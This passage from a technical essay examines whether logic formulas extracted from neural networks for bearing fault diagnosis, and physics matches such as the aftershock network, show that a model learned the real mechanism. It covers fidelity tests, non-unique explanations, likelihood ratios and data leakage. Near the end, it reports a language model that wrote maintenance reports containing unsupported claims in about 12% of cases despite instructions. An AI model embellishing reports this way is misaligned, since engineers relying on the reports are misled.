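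The formulas for power spectra don't have this problem, because 795 Hz is the same frequency on any machine. They are the easiest formulas to read in the two papers, so it is also easy to see that they overlap.

### Running the formula alone

The direct test is to write the printed formula as a separate program, run it on the same recordings as the network and count how often the two agree. For *N* recordings, the fidelity is

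$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of recordings on which formula and network give the same verdict}}{N}$$

Neither bearing paper reports the formula's fidelity to the network, and accuracy is a poor substitute. The 2022 paper's test set has 200 recordings. If the network and the formula each misclassified nine of them, their fidelity would be 100% with the same nine errors but 91% with no errors in common, because they would then disagree on 18 recordings. Chen, Lu and colleagues also average their errors over ten training runs but print one formula for each condition, so the error in the table may not be the error of the formula next to it.

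High fidelity on ordinary recordings can also be uninformative. If the network and the formula both classify every recording correctly, they will always agree, even if their rules are otherwise unrelated. A better test set would include recordings with added noise, recordings from other machines and recordings that only just satisfy the formula, since the network or the formula might be wrong on these and the two could then disagree.

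Another test removes one clause at a time. The inner-race formula joins three clauses with "and", so removing one can only make it easier to satisfy. If we remove the third-layer unit for "below 0.04 throughout 45–52" from the network, some recordings may newly count as inner-race damage, but none should stop counting. The printed formula without that clause predicts exactly which recordings will change. A single change in the wrong direction would prove that the printed formula is not the one in the network. If nothing changes, the clause may be correct but have no effect on these verdicts, and its agreement with bearing physics would not help explain them.

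One can also edit the 128 numbers directly. Raising the value at position 48 from 0.03 to 0.05 breaks one clause and should cancel a verdict of inner-race damage. Editing positions outside the formula may be more revealing. Even with every permitted shift of the first window, the inner-race formula covers only 40 of the 128 positions, so changes to the other 88 should never affect the verdict. But the encoder uses all 128 margins, so if its intervals do vary, a change at position 100 could move a window somewhere else and flip the verdict. A few hundred random edits would probably expose this.

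These edits test how the network responds to changes in the 128 numbers, not to changes in the vibration they come from. A change to the raw signal would alter many of the numbers at once, so it would rarely flip just one predicate.

A temporal logic network should pass all of these tests perfectly, because its makers present the formula as the whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on ordinary networks, reports that the part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explains 60–80% of the variation in it. The review gives redundant pathways as one reason, since a network may do the same thing in several places. If a temporal logic network got similar figures, its formula would describe only part of what the network computes.

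Better engineering could remove some of the doubts before any testing. Unlike earlier methods, *TLINet* (2024) approximates the maximum in a way that still evaluates correctly whether a signal satisfies an STL formula. *GradSTL*, by Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, goes further by providing a formally verified program for evaluating STL during training, which rules out mistakes such as a wrong sign in the code for "and". Neither would help if the encoder picks a new interval for each recording or a classifier combines the scores afterwards.

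### How STELLE measures faithfulness

In *Guided by Stars* (2025), Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues promise logically faithful explanations from STELLE, a system that classifies signals such as body movements and heart recordings. STELLE scores each signal against a fixed list of at least 1,000 short STL formulas and passes the adjusted scores to an ordinary neural network, which chooses the class. To explain a decision, it estimates which formulas influenced the network most and joins them with "and".

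STELLE edits these formulas before it displays them. It shifts the thresholds so that each formula better separates the signal from signals in other classes, and it negates any formula that the signal violates. Suppose the original formula is "reaches 2.0 at least once", the signal peaks at 2.5, and the highest peak in any other class is 2.2. Both peaks exceed 2.0, so STELLE raises the threshold to 2.35, halfway between them. The new formula separates the signal from the other classes, but the network based its decision on the formula with 2.0.

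The main measure is local separability, the percentage of training signals from other classes that fall on the opposite side of the explanation from the signal being explained. Every explanation scored 100% on the three datasets that Ferfoglia and colleagues examined, which is not very surprising, since the editing step aims for this separation. The measure uses the signals' true classes, not the network's predictions, so it can't show whether the formula matches what the network computes. It also ignores other signals of the same class, so a formula true of just one recording could get a perfect score.

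STELLE also builds a formula for each class as a whole from the true labels of the training signals. Ferfoglia and colleagues chose these labels over the network's predictions to keep the network's biases out of the formulas. That is sensible for describing the classes, but the biases are part of what the network computes, so a faithful formula would have to include them.

These formulas for whole classes scored 60.6%, 71.4% and 71.8% overall on the three datasets. On signals that the network classified correctly, they scored between 59.9% and 74.5%. These scores come closest to measuring fidelity, because the network's output matches the label on those signals. On the dataset of people imitating epileptic seizures and everyday movements, the formulas scored 95.9% on the signals that the network got wrong. A faithful formula should repeat the network's mistakes, so this high score suggests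 that the two disagree, although it is based on only about eight of the 138 test signals.

*Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025), an earlier and shorter paper by the same group, promised "faithful, logic-grounded explanations" when the experiments were still being planned. In that version the scores went through a single linear layer, so each formula's contribution was a weight times a score. The later version replaced this layer with a network that can be deeper, and it has to estimate the contributions. This makes the classifier more flexible, but its verdicts follow less directly from the formulas.

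### When several explanations pass the same test

So far, the network's design has fixed which unit stands for which operator. To get a formula for an ordinary neural network, someone would have to look for the operators among its internal values. Researchers usually check such an explanation by running the network on one input, replacing some of its internal values with those from another input, and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The percentage of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

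Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, on the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first.

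Researchers first searched a small network for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85 that worked perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

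The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training the network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Looking for the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

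Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that any network matches any algorithm, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers need this map to translate the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. The paper also reports a 100% match for language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence.

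Both results have good replies. The simplest is to limit the map, for example to linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem then does not arise in this form. But a strict limit can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In their experiments, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so the map's complexity may be informative even when the match itself is not.

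Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the position that an explanation suffices if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats passing the causal tests as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, and compares the ways a network could implement an interpretation instead of judging the interpretation alone.

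The design of a temporal logic network fixes in advance which unit computes each logical operator, such as "always" or "and", so nobody can adjust the translation from network to formula until it fits. This is an advantage over extracting a formula from an ordinary network, provided that the intervals stay fixed and no classifier comes after the logic. The 2024 network and STELLE both lose part of this advantage because each ends in a classifier that has to be explained separately.

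The results make it harder to interpret a match between bearing physics and a formula extracted from an ordinary network. If thousands of formulas pass the same causal tests, some may well include high energy in a resonance band as a condition. An engineer who picks one of these because it makes physical sense has used the physics to choose it, so its agreement with the physics isn't evidence of how the network decides.

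## Could a network that missed the mechanism produce the same match?

Suppose that a printed formula is exactly what a network computes, and that a bearing specialist judges it consistent with the physics of strikes and ringing. The network may have learned the mechanism, meaning that its diagnosis depends on some trace of balls striking a pit at the diagnosed location. Or it may have learned some other difference between the recordings, and the formula matches the physics by coincidence. The match is evidence for the first possibility only if it would be less likely under the second.

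### Loose and tight matches

Bayes's rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{missed} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{missed})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{missed})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the match leaves the odds where they were, however impressive it looks.

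Two hypothetical criteria show how much this matters. Under a loose criterion, a formula matches if it requires high energy in some frequency band. Under a strict one, it must contain a time interval within 2% of the calculated time between strikes.

| | Loose match | Tight match |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the network learned the mechanism | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a match if it missed the mechanism | 0.80 | 0.02 |
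| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 35 |
| A match raises a probability of 50% to | 54% | 97% |
| A match raises a probability of 10% to | 12% | 80% |
| A failed match lowers a probability of 50% to | 20% | 23% |

A network that learned the mechanism is less likely to pass the tight test than the loose one, but passing the tight test is much stronger evidence that it learned the mechanism. Failing the loose test would be slightly more informative than failing the tight one (bottom row), but almost no formula fails the loose test.

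A report that a formula agrees with theory helps estimate only the top row. The second row also needs an estimate, which training on shuffled labels would help provide. Repeating a loose match adds little evidence. Three independent matches, each with a ratio of 1.19, would raise a probability of 50% to only 63%. The three bearing papers aren't independent, since Gang Chen worked on all of them.

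### What the bearing formulas have in common

Chen, Liu and Chen base their match on strikes that make the machine ring and concentrate energy in certain frequency bands, as do Chen, Lu and colleagues. All three kinds of damage produce such strikes, so this mechanism explains why a damaged bearing sounds different from a healthy one, but not how a formula distinguishes inner-race damage from outer-race damage.

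The 2022 test set for inner-race damage had 110 recordings with that damage, 60 with damage elsewhere and 30 from healthy bearings. A network that detected only strikes and ringing would classify all 170 recordings of damaged bearings as inner-race damage and be wrong about 60, an error rate of 30% across the test set. The actual network made no errors, so it must have used some other difference between the recordings as well. That difference could be part of the mechanism, such as the spacing of the strikes, but the paper doesn't identify it. Neither paper predicts from theory which band should go with which fault.

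A formula can also meet such a loose standard by chance. If each condition is equally likely to require a high or low value, a formula with three conditions has an 88% chance of including at least one that requires a high value. In the 2022 paper, the three fault formulas contain three conditions that require high values and five that require low ones, while both conditions for a healthy bearing require high values.

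The formulas that Tian and colleagues learned from the Case Western Reserve recordings do better. All eight events in their three fault formulas require high values, and the single condition for a healthy bearing requires low ones. If a coin toss decided whether each of the nine required high or low values, this pattern would appear on average once in 512 attempts. This is decent evidence that the network distinguishes damaged bearings from healthy ones by their peaks, but it doesn't indicate where the damage is. The pattern did not hold on the team's own test rig, where the healthy formula also requires high power.

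The three studies print five formulas for inner-race damage:

| Study and recordings | Quantity | Must be high | Must be low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Liu and Chen, fixed speed | Second temporal moment of component 6 of 8 | Above 0.2 at least once in 0.19–0.58 on the normalised frequency axis | – |
| Chen, Liu and Chen, variable speed, inner against outer race only | Second temporal moment of components 2 and 5 of 8 | Above 0.11 at least once in 0.08–0.19, and above 0.44 at least once in 0.08–0.56 | – |
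| Chen, Lu and colleagues | Second temporal moment of four components joined together | At least 0.05 throughout positions 58–66 (shifted) | Below 0.3 throughout 14–31, and below 0.04 throughout 45–52 |
| Tian and colleagues, Case Western Reserve | Output of filters 3 and 13 over time | One peak in each, in order | – |
| Tian and colleagues, own rig | Normalised power | A peak in any one of three bands, near 50, 850 and 2,170 Hz | – |

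All five require some quantity to exceed a threshold somewhere, but they otherwise have little in common. They use different quantities, most of which can't be converted to the same scale.

The first and third formulas come closest to a fair comparison, because both papers cite the same earlier study for their rig and both sampled 12,000 times a second. If frequencies run in order from the first component to the last, which is the simplest assumption, the 2020 formula concerns a range between 3,750 and 4,500 Hz. The high window of the 2022 formula lies near 3,000 Hz. The formulas don't confirm each other, although one recording could satisfy both.

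A specialist could easily explain why the bands disagree, because resonance bands move when the mounting changes. If the bands had agreed, the specialist could have explained that too, by pointing to the shared rig. Since the specialist's account fits either outcome, neither outcome gives it much support.

The 2020 paper also contains a clause that fits the physics but apparently does nothing. Its formula for rolling-element damage offers two alternatives, one of which requires component 6 to stay at or above 0.945 from about 0.32 to 0.67 on the frequency axis. A reader could take that high threshold as a sign of energy concentrated by strikes. But any recording that met it would also exceed 0.2 somewhere in 0.19–0.58, and so satisfy the inner-race formula. The inner-race formula made no errors in training, and its training set included 150 recordings of rolling-element damage. If the formulas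 are printed correctly, none of those 150 satisfied the clause, and the other alternative must account for every one that the rolling-element formula recognised.

### Strike periods and the 2024 formulas

Only the formulas for the Case Western Reserve recordings place events in time, so only they could match the interval between strikes. The calculated intervals for this motor are 6.17 milliseconds for an inner-race pit, 7.08 for a ball pit and 9.31 for an outer-race pit. The 6.3-millisecond limit between events is 2.2% longer than the inner-race value, just outside the 2% standard for a tight match. Such a near match would be impressive if the network had learned the limit, but Tian and colleagues set it beforehand for every fault. The limit would appear in the formula whatever the network had learned, so the near match is equally likely with or without the mechanism, a likelihood ratio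 of exactly 1.

The times in milliseconds may be wrong. Each recording has 1,024 samples, which last 85.3 milliseconds at 12,000 samples a second. But the formula for a healthy bearing covers 0 to 32 milliseconds, and every interval printed in the other formulas ends by 25.4 milliseconds. At 32,000 samples a second, the rate on Tian and colleagues' own rig, 1,024 samples last exactly 32 milliseconds. If the times were converted at that rate, the limit of 6.3 milliseconds would be about 200 samples, a round number that someone might have chosen.

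The most likely explanation is that someone converted sample numbers into time at the wrong rate. The alternative is that the printed formulas cover only the first 32 milliseconds of each recording. If the rate was wrong, every printed time must be multiplied by 2.67, and the limit becomes about 17 milliseconds, which is not close to any of the three strike periods.

| Part of the inner-race formula | As printed | If the conversion used the wrong rate |
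|---|---|---|
| Limit between the two events | 6.3 ms | 16.8 ms |
| Length of the window for the first peak | 10.0 ms | 26.7 ms |
| Length of the range open to the second peak | 9.3 ms | 24.8 ms |

The other two rows matter more for the diagnosis. This analysis assumes that both filters respond to every strike and that each strike is instantaneous. The window for the first peak is longer than the time between strikes for any of the three faults, so it always contains a strike. Under the definition of "until", the starting point can move, so the second peak can fall anywhere from 20.6 to 29.9 milliseconds. That range also contains a strike whichever part is damaged, except in roughly one outer-race recording in a thousand. All three faults would therefore meet the timing conditions of the inner-race formula.

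Tian and colleagues' diagrams suggest a stricter interpretation, in which the second peak must fall between 20.6 and 22.6 milliseconds after the recording starts. If recordings start at random moments, a strike falls in that window in 32% of recordings with inner-race damage, 28% with ball damage and 21% with outer-race damage. A network that relied on whether a strike falls in that window could not have reached 97.73% accuracy. On either interpretation, the network must tell the faults apart mostly by the responses of the unprinted filters.

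A reader looking for matches can still find some, but they could be coincidences. The two windows in the inner-race formula start 12.8 milliseconds apart, within 4% of two inner-race periods. In the outer-race formula, two of the four windows start 19.2 milliseconds apart, within about 3% of two outer-race periods. A gap chosen at random would come as close to some multiple of the inner-race period 15% of the time. Four windows have six gaps between them, so if we treat the gaps as independent, the chance of at least one comparable match for the outer race is about 55%. Measuring from the middles or ends of the windows would give more chances to find a match.

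The formulas for Tian and colleagues' own rig are too coarse for this kind of comparison. A spectrum computed from 1,024 samples, taken at 32,000 samples a second, can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 31 Hz apart, and that gap is larger than the shaft's rotation frequency.

### Equally accurate models

A network can miss the mechanism and still be accurate because a dataset usually allows many good rules. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He imagined choosing the best five out of 30 variables for a regression. There are 142,506 ways to do so, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well while suggesting different accounts of which variables matter. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models *h* whose error *L* is within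 some small margin ε of the best model's:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\,h : L(h) \le L(h_{best}) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

Recordings of inner-race damage can differ from the rest in several ways at once. The strikes come at a certain rate, the bursts grow and fade with each turn of the shaft, and the shock reaches the sensor by a different path. The particular bearing may also have unusual features. If any of the other differences also separates the recordings, training for accuracy alone does not favor the strike rate.

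In the 2022 bearing paper, Chen, Lu and colleagues compared their network with an older method that searches for temporal logic formulas in a fixed order. After 80 minutes, both classified every recording in the rolling-element test correctly. The paper prints only the network's formula, so readers can't tell whether the older method's formula also resembled bearing physics.

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The team, which shares two surnames but no authors with the 2020 paper, trained several versions of one network on Paderborn University's recordings of artificially damaged bearings. One version had to output the characteristic fault frequency along with its diagnosis, and another gave only the diagnosis. In a third, the part that outputs the frequency received random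 numbers instead of information about the signal.

| Version | Accuracy, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis, fault frequency and location of impacts | 98.68% |
| Diagnosis only | 98.52% |
| Frequency output fed with random numbers | 98.35% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With three other network designs, adding the extra outputs changed accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. The diagnosis-only network may also contain the fault frequency, but we can't tell from its accuracy. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in tiny logic networks, where two different algorithms for a single network both passed the causal tests perfectly.

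If 20 networks trained from different random starts all required high values in the same band, the choice of band would clearly come from the data rather than the random start. Chen, Lu and colleagues already had ten training runs for each condition, and printing all ten formulas would have shown how stable the match was. Even if the runs agreed, the match could come from a quirk shared by every recording of that bearing rather than from the mechanism.

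### The aftershock network

The best-documented case of a physical match with an equally accurate alternative comes from earthquake research. A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and aftershocks follow. Researchers have traditionally predicted where aftershocks will occur using Coulomb failure stress, which estimates whether this stress change pushes nearby faults towards slipping.

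DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, 2018) trained a neural network on more than 131,000 pairs of mainshocks and aftershocks. The network took in the components of the stress change in one cell of a grid around the rupture and estimated the probability of aftershocks there. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random cell with aftershocks scores higher than a random cell without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network scored 0.849 on new earthquakes, against 0.583 for Coulomb stress.

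DeVries and colleagues then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities. The maximum change in shear stress, the sum of the absolute stress components and the von Mises yield criterion each explained more than 98% of the variance in the forecasts. Engineers use the von Mises criterion to judge when metal under combined stresses will deform permanently. The researchers called the learned pattern "physically interpretable" and suggested that these quantities may control how earthquakes trigger aftershocks.

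That numerical match is much more exact than anything in the bearing papers, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. If the figures are squared correlations, any two of the three quantities must share at least 92% of their variance. The network's forecasts would therefore agree with all three whichever one mattered, or if none did and something closely related to them was responsible.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed that a much simpler model could match the network's result. They replaced the network, which had 13,451 adjustable parameters, with a two-parameter logistic regression on one stress quantity, equivalent to a single artificial neuron. Its AUC was 0.85. They also noted that members of the team that built the network had reached about this accuracy in 2017 with the same stress quantities and no neural network.

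They then dropped stress altogether and used only the distance *r* from the rupture and the average slip *d* of the mainshock, both in metres:

$$P(\text{aftershocks}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10.18 \,-\, 2.32\log_{10} r \,+\, 1.16\log_{10} d)}}$$

The AUC rose slightly, to 0.86. With one metre of slip, the model gives a probability of 0.71 at 10 kilometres and 0.33 at 50. Training used equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, so these are scores rather than real frequencies. Of the cells that scored above 0.5, only 5.4% had aftershocks. Since 2.32 is twice 1.16, the score depends only on *d*/*r*², and doubling the distance has the same effect as cutting the slip to a quarter.

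Stress changes shrink with distance and grow with slip. A network that had learned only that aftershocks cluster around big ruptures would therefore produce forecasts that match the von Mises criterion quite well, so the high agreement is probably only modest evidence that the network learned the mechanism. *Nature* published the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. A review from the same month, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), rewrites the distance-and-slip model in a physical form, so both that model and the network could be interpreted physically.

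Later work partly restored the case for stress. *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* (Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test, which measured how well each method estimates the number of aftershocks in a cell, not just whether there are any. Simple stress quantities did better than both Coulomb stress and the distance-and-slip model. So stress may contain information that distance and slip lack and that the easier test didn't reveal.

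*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) notes that physical forecasts still seldom beat the standard statistical model on earthquakes that happen after the forecast. *Spatial Clustering of Aftershocks Impacts the Performance of Physics-Based Earthquake Forecasting Models* (2021) considers one possible reason, that aftershocks cluster so tightly that a statistical model already puts them in nearly the right places. If so, most aftershocks fall where both kinds of model predict them, and only the exceptions can show which model is right.

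### Rules supplied in training

In some systems, the designers provide the physics. A logic tensor network is a neural network trained to satisfy logical statements, each with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In *Expert Knowledge Induced Logic Tensor Networks*, Radtke and Bock (2022) specified how each bearing fault should look in the envelope spectrum and measured how similar each recording was to the expected pattern. They used this similarity in training several networks, which outperformed the ordinary versions on two bearing datasets.

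This is a sensible way to use expert knowledge, especially when data are scarce. But a later match is then almost no evidence that the network discovered the mechanism, because training pushed it towards that match. A mismatch is more interesting, and a recording that breaks the supplied rule despite training deserves an engineer's attention. Radtke and Bock say their approach helps show whether fault signals behave as expected or other effects influence them.

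Some supplied rules contain no physics at all. Onchis and Hogea (2025), in *Logic Meets Attention*, trained a network to recognise gear and bearing faults with two kinds of rule. One says that a recording labelled with a fault belongs to that fault and no other. The other says that a recording close to a typical example of a fault, in the network's own internal representation, belongs to that fault too. If α is the degree of truth of each of *R* rules, training maximises

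$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}(1 - \alpha_i)^2}$$

For three rules with truth values of 1, 1 and 0.4, this gives 0.65. Squaring makes a badly broken rule count for more than several slightly broken ones.

On a gearbox dataset with nine conditions, the rules raised F1, a score that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, from 0.756 to 0.899. Onchis and Hogea conclude that every prediction remains "traceable to interpretable rules". But any accurate classifier whose internal representations form clear groups would satisfy these rules, regardless of what it had learned about gears. Their recordings are also only 20 samples long, or one millisecond at 20,000 samples a second. Strikes in the Case Western Reserve motor come at least six milliseconds apart, so a recording that short could hardly show how often they occur.

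### How to make a match harder to achieve

The simplest improvement is to write down a numerical prediction before training. For the lightest load on the Case Western Reserve motor, engineers could require the inner-race formula to contain an interval within 2% of 6.17 milliseconds. If a network that missed the mechanism produced intervals at random between 0 and 20 milliseconds, it would pass 1.2% of the time. Also accepting intervals within 2% of two or three times that value would raise this to 7.4%, so engineers should specify in advance which multiples count.

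Testing at a second speed makes the prediction stricter. At the heaviest load, the motor turns more slowly and the interval should grow to about 6.4 milliseconds, so almost any fixed interval that passed at the lightest load would fail. A network could also learn the mechanism and still fail, for example by using the way bursts grow and fade with each turn of the shaft. This is why the invented figure for a tight match was 0.70 rather than 1.

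When theory gives no number to check a formula against, specialists can still rate formulas learned from real and shuffled labels without knowing which are which. The share of shuffled-label formulas they accept estimates the chance of a match without the mechanism. Real formulas paired with the wrong fault names would be harder to reject, because their bands and thresholds are plausible and only knowledge of the particular fault can reveal the mismatch.

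An even simpler version would give specialists the three fault formulas from one study, with the fault names removed, and ask them to match each formula to its fault. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in six, and would do so on four separate rigs once in 1,296 attempts. Specialists probably couldn't do this with the 2022 formulas, because bearing theory doesn't predict what should happen at positions 58–66.

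Raters should also see the formula without commentary, because a writer who knows bearing physics can propose a plausible match for almost any result. In the 2026 study from Xi'an, a language model wrote maintenance reports from the network's outputs. Its detailed instructions were to add nothing unsupported, but about 12% of its reports contained unsupported claims. One called the frequency evidence "consistent with resonance behavior", although nothing in the outputs concerned resonance.

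The same study allows a stricter check of individual diagnoses. For each recording, the network outputs a fault frequency in hertz, which an engineer can compare with the value calculated from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. On the Paderborn recordings, the network's output differed from the calculated value by 6.17 Hz on average. The calculated frequencies are 76.32 Hz for the outer race and 123.68 Hz for the inner race.

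The study's error counts give a likelihood ratio from real data. Among fault diagnoses, 80.4% of the correct ones came with a frequency within 5 Hz of the calculated value, compared with 2.2% of the wrong ones (5 of 230). The ratio is 37, close to the ratio for the invented tight match. On recordings from Jiangnan University at three different speeds, it is about 9, but that figure is based on only 15 wrong diagnoses.

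These ratios concern whether a diagnosis is right, not whether the network learned the mechanism, because Chen, Liu and colleagues trained it to output the calculated frequency of the labelled fault. At a single speed, each fault has one frequency, so a network could recognise the fault by any means and output the matching frequency. The group left the Case Western Reserve recordings out of this evaluation for that reason. The Paderborn recordings have the same weakness, since a two-entry table would give the exact frequency for every fault the network classified correctly.

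The mixed speeds at Jiangnan make a lookup harder. Using the best constant for each fault would give an average error of 9.37 Hz. The network's average error was 6.10 Hz, so it had learned something about speed. It probably wasn't measuring the time between strikes, because a 16-millisecond Paderborn window holds only about 1.2 outer-race periods and the Jiangnan windows hold between 0.8 and 1.4. Chen, Liu and colleagues presume that the network relies on the shape of the signal, such as how quickly the ringing dies away.

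The check also misses errors that both outputs share. On the Paderborn recordings, the network classified 182 damaged bearings as healthy. For these, the frequency output also tended to be close to the shaft frequency, its training target for healthy bearings.

To discourage lookups, the group stretched or compressed half of the training recordings in time, by factors from 0.8 to 1.25, and adjusted the target frequency to match. But this changes the pitch of the ringing by the same factor as the strike rate, so a network could work out the adjustment from the ringing alone. In a real machine, changing the speed changes the strike rate but leaves the resonance bands roughly where they were.

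Changing the bearing would be a better test. If the Case Western Reserve motor had a bearing with eight balls instead of nine and otherwise similar proportions, the inner-race strike rate at the lightest load would fall from 162 to 144 Hz, while the shaft speed and most of the structure stayed the same. Given recordings long enough to contain several strikes, a network that measures the spacing between strikes should output about 144 Hz, while one that identifies the fault and speed and then outputs the rate it learned for them should still output 162 Hz.

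## Does the formula track the fault or something recorded with it?

A learned formula can state exactly what the network computes, be easy to read and agree with bearing physics, yet still depend on a condition recorded along with the fault rather than on the fault itself. Suppose a laboratory has one healthy bearing and one with a pit in the inner race, and a technician presses the pitted one more tightly into its housing. The tight fit makes the structure ring more strongly near 3,000 Hz. A formula that requires high energy near 3,000 Hz will then classify every recording correctly, and a bearing specialist will recognise the band as a resonance. But the formula would also classify a healthy bearing as having inner-race damage if it were pressed in just as tightly.

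Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the data at hand but isn't part of the failure mechanism. In vibration data, shortcuts can come from the individual bearing, its mounting, or the background noise and sensor position in a recording session. Test accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut is missing from the test recordings.

### Training and test pieces from the same recordings

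Chen, Liu and Chen cut the 600 pieces for each condition from three recordings, about 200 from each. For the inner-race formula, they trained on 450 of the inner-race pieces and tested on the other 150. The test set was smaller than the set of pieces from any one recording, so every inner-race piece in it came from a recording that had also supplied at least 50 or so training pieces.

Even under these easy conditions, the formula barely worked. With a threshold of 0.2, its worst margin was +0.053 in training and −0.033 in the test. Chen, Liu and Chen suggest that noise or a difference between the training and test data caused the lower test margin. If pieces of the same recordings can differ that much, recordings from a new bearing could easily differ more.

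In 2022, Chen, Lu and colleagues used 220 pieces for each condition, each 85 milliseconds long. Together, the pieces for one condition last less than 19 seconds and could have come from a single recording. The paper does not describe any separation by recording or by bearing, or give the number of bearings for each fault.

In the 2024 study by Tian and colleagues, no test score on the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) recordings can show whether the network learned to recognise a fault or the particular bearing that has it. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, point out that the dataset has only one set of bearings for each combination of fault type, size and location. A class such as "a 0.007-inch pit in the inner race" therefore also identifies a particular bearing. Tian and colleagues used the recordings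 at the lightest load and put 80% of the windows for each of their ten conditions into training and 20% into the test, so the test windows came from the same bearings as the training windows, and almost certainly from the same ten-second recordings.

Their selection from the Machinery Failure Prevention Technology (MFPT) recordings contains a more obvious shortcut:

| Condition | Load on the bearing | Samples per second |
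|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 270 lb | 97,656 |
| Inner-race damage | 50 lb | 48,828 |
| Outer-race damage | 300 lb | 48,828 |

Tian and colleagues do not describe any resampling. Without it, a 4,000 Hz vibration spans about 24 samples per cycle in the healthy recordings and 12 in the others, so a filter defined in samples would respond differently to the two groups even if every bearing were healthy. The load could then separate inner-race from outer-race damage, so in principle a network could reach the reported 98.86% without detecting any damage.

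### Tests on new bearings

These papers followed the usual practice in the field. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, call the problem data leakage, because information about the test bearings leaks into training. They cite an earlier review in which 40 of 41 papers using the CWRU recordings had designs open to this leakage. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that they examined themselves, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one did not explain its split. Sixteen reported results of 98% or higher.

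Scores fall sharply when no bearing appears in both the training and test data. The table shows three comparisons, all of which used CWRU recordings. Rosa and colleagues summarise two of them from earlier work, and Vieira and colleagues made the third.

| Study | Model and measure | Familiar damaged bearings | New damaged bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendriks and colleagues, 2022 | Convolutional networks, accuracy over seven classes | 95% | 53% |
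| Abburi and colleagues, 2023 | Naive Bayes, accuracy over four classes | 85.8% | 69.5% |
| Vieira and colleagues, 2025 | Convolutional network, area under the curve (AUC) | 100% | 63.2% |

The two accuracy comparisons probably understate the effect in one respect, because CWRU has only one pair of healthy bearings and both studies used that pair in training and testing. But they may also overstate it, because changing the split changes the training data, so a lower score could come from poorer training. Abburi and colleagues also trained on damage at one end of the motor and tested on damage at the other.

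Vieira and colleagues ruled out differences in training by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. They trained each network on three recordings, one for each fault type, all with the same load and pit size. The average AUC, which would be 50% for guessing, was 100% on the same bearings at other loads and 63.2% on new bearings.

The pits in the new bearings also differed in size, because the laboratory had used a separate bearing for each size. Some of the drop may therefore come from pit size, although a useful diagnostic rule would have to work across pit sizes too. Vieira and colleagues found that the most influential features in one of the networks took similar values in all recordings of the same bearing, but often different values in other bearings with the same type of damage. On new bearings, this network had an AUC of 94.8% for inner-race damage,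 78.7% for ball damage and 53.9% for outer-race damage. It had probably learned something general about inner-race damage and almost nothing about outer-race damage.

Features taken from bearing theory may transfer better. In a separate experiment with twelve damaged bearings in training, the convolutional network scored between 63.2% and 74.5% on new CWRU bearings, depending on the form of the input. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 85.1%. Its inputs included the strength of the envelope spectrum at the characteristic fault frequencies and general statistics such as the size of the peaks. On recordings from the University of Ottawa, which tested five bearings for each type of fault, the network scored 93.1% and the forest 85.6%. Physics-based inputs therefore seem to help most when there are few bearings to learn from, but they don't guarantee the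 best result.

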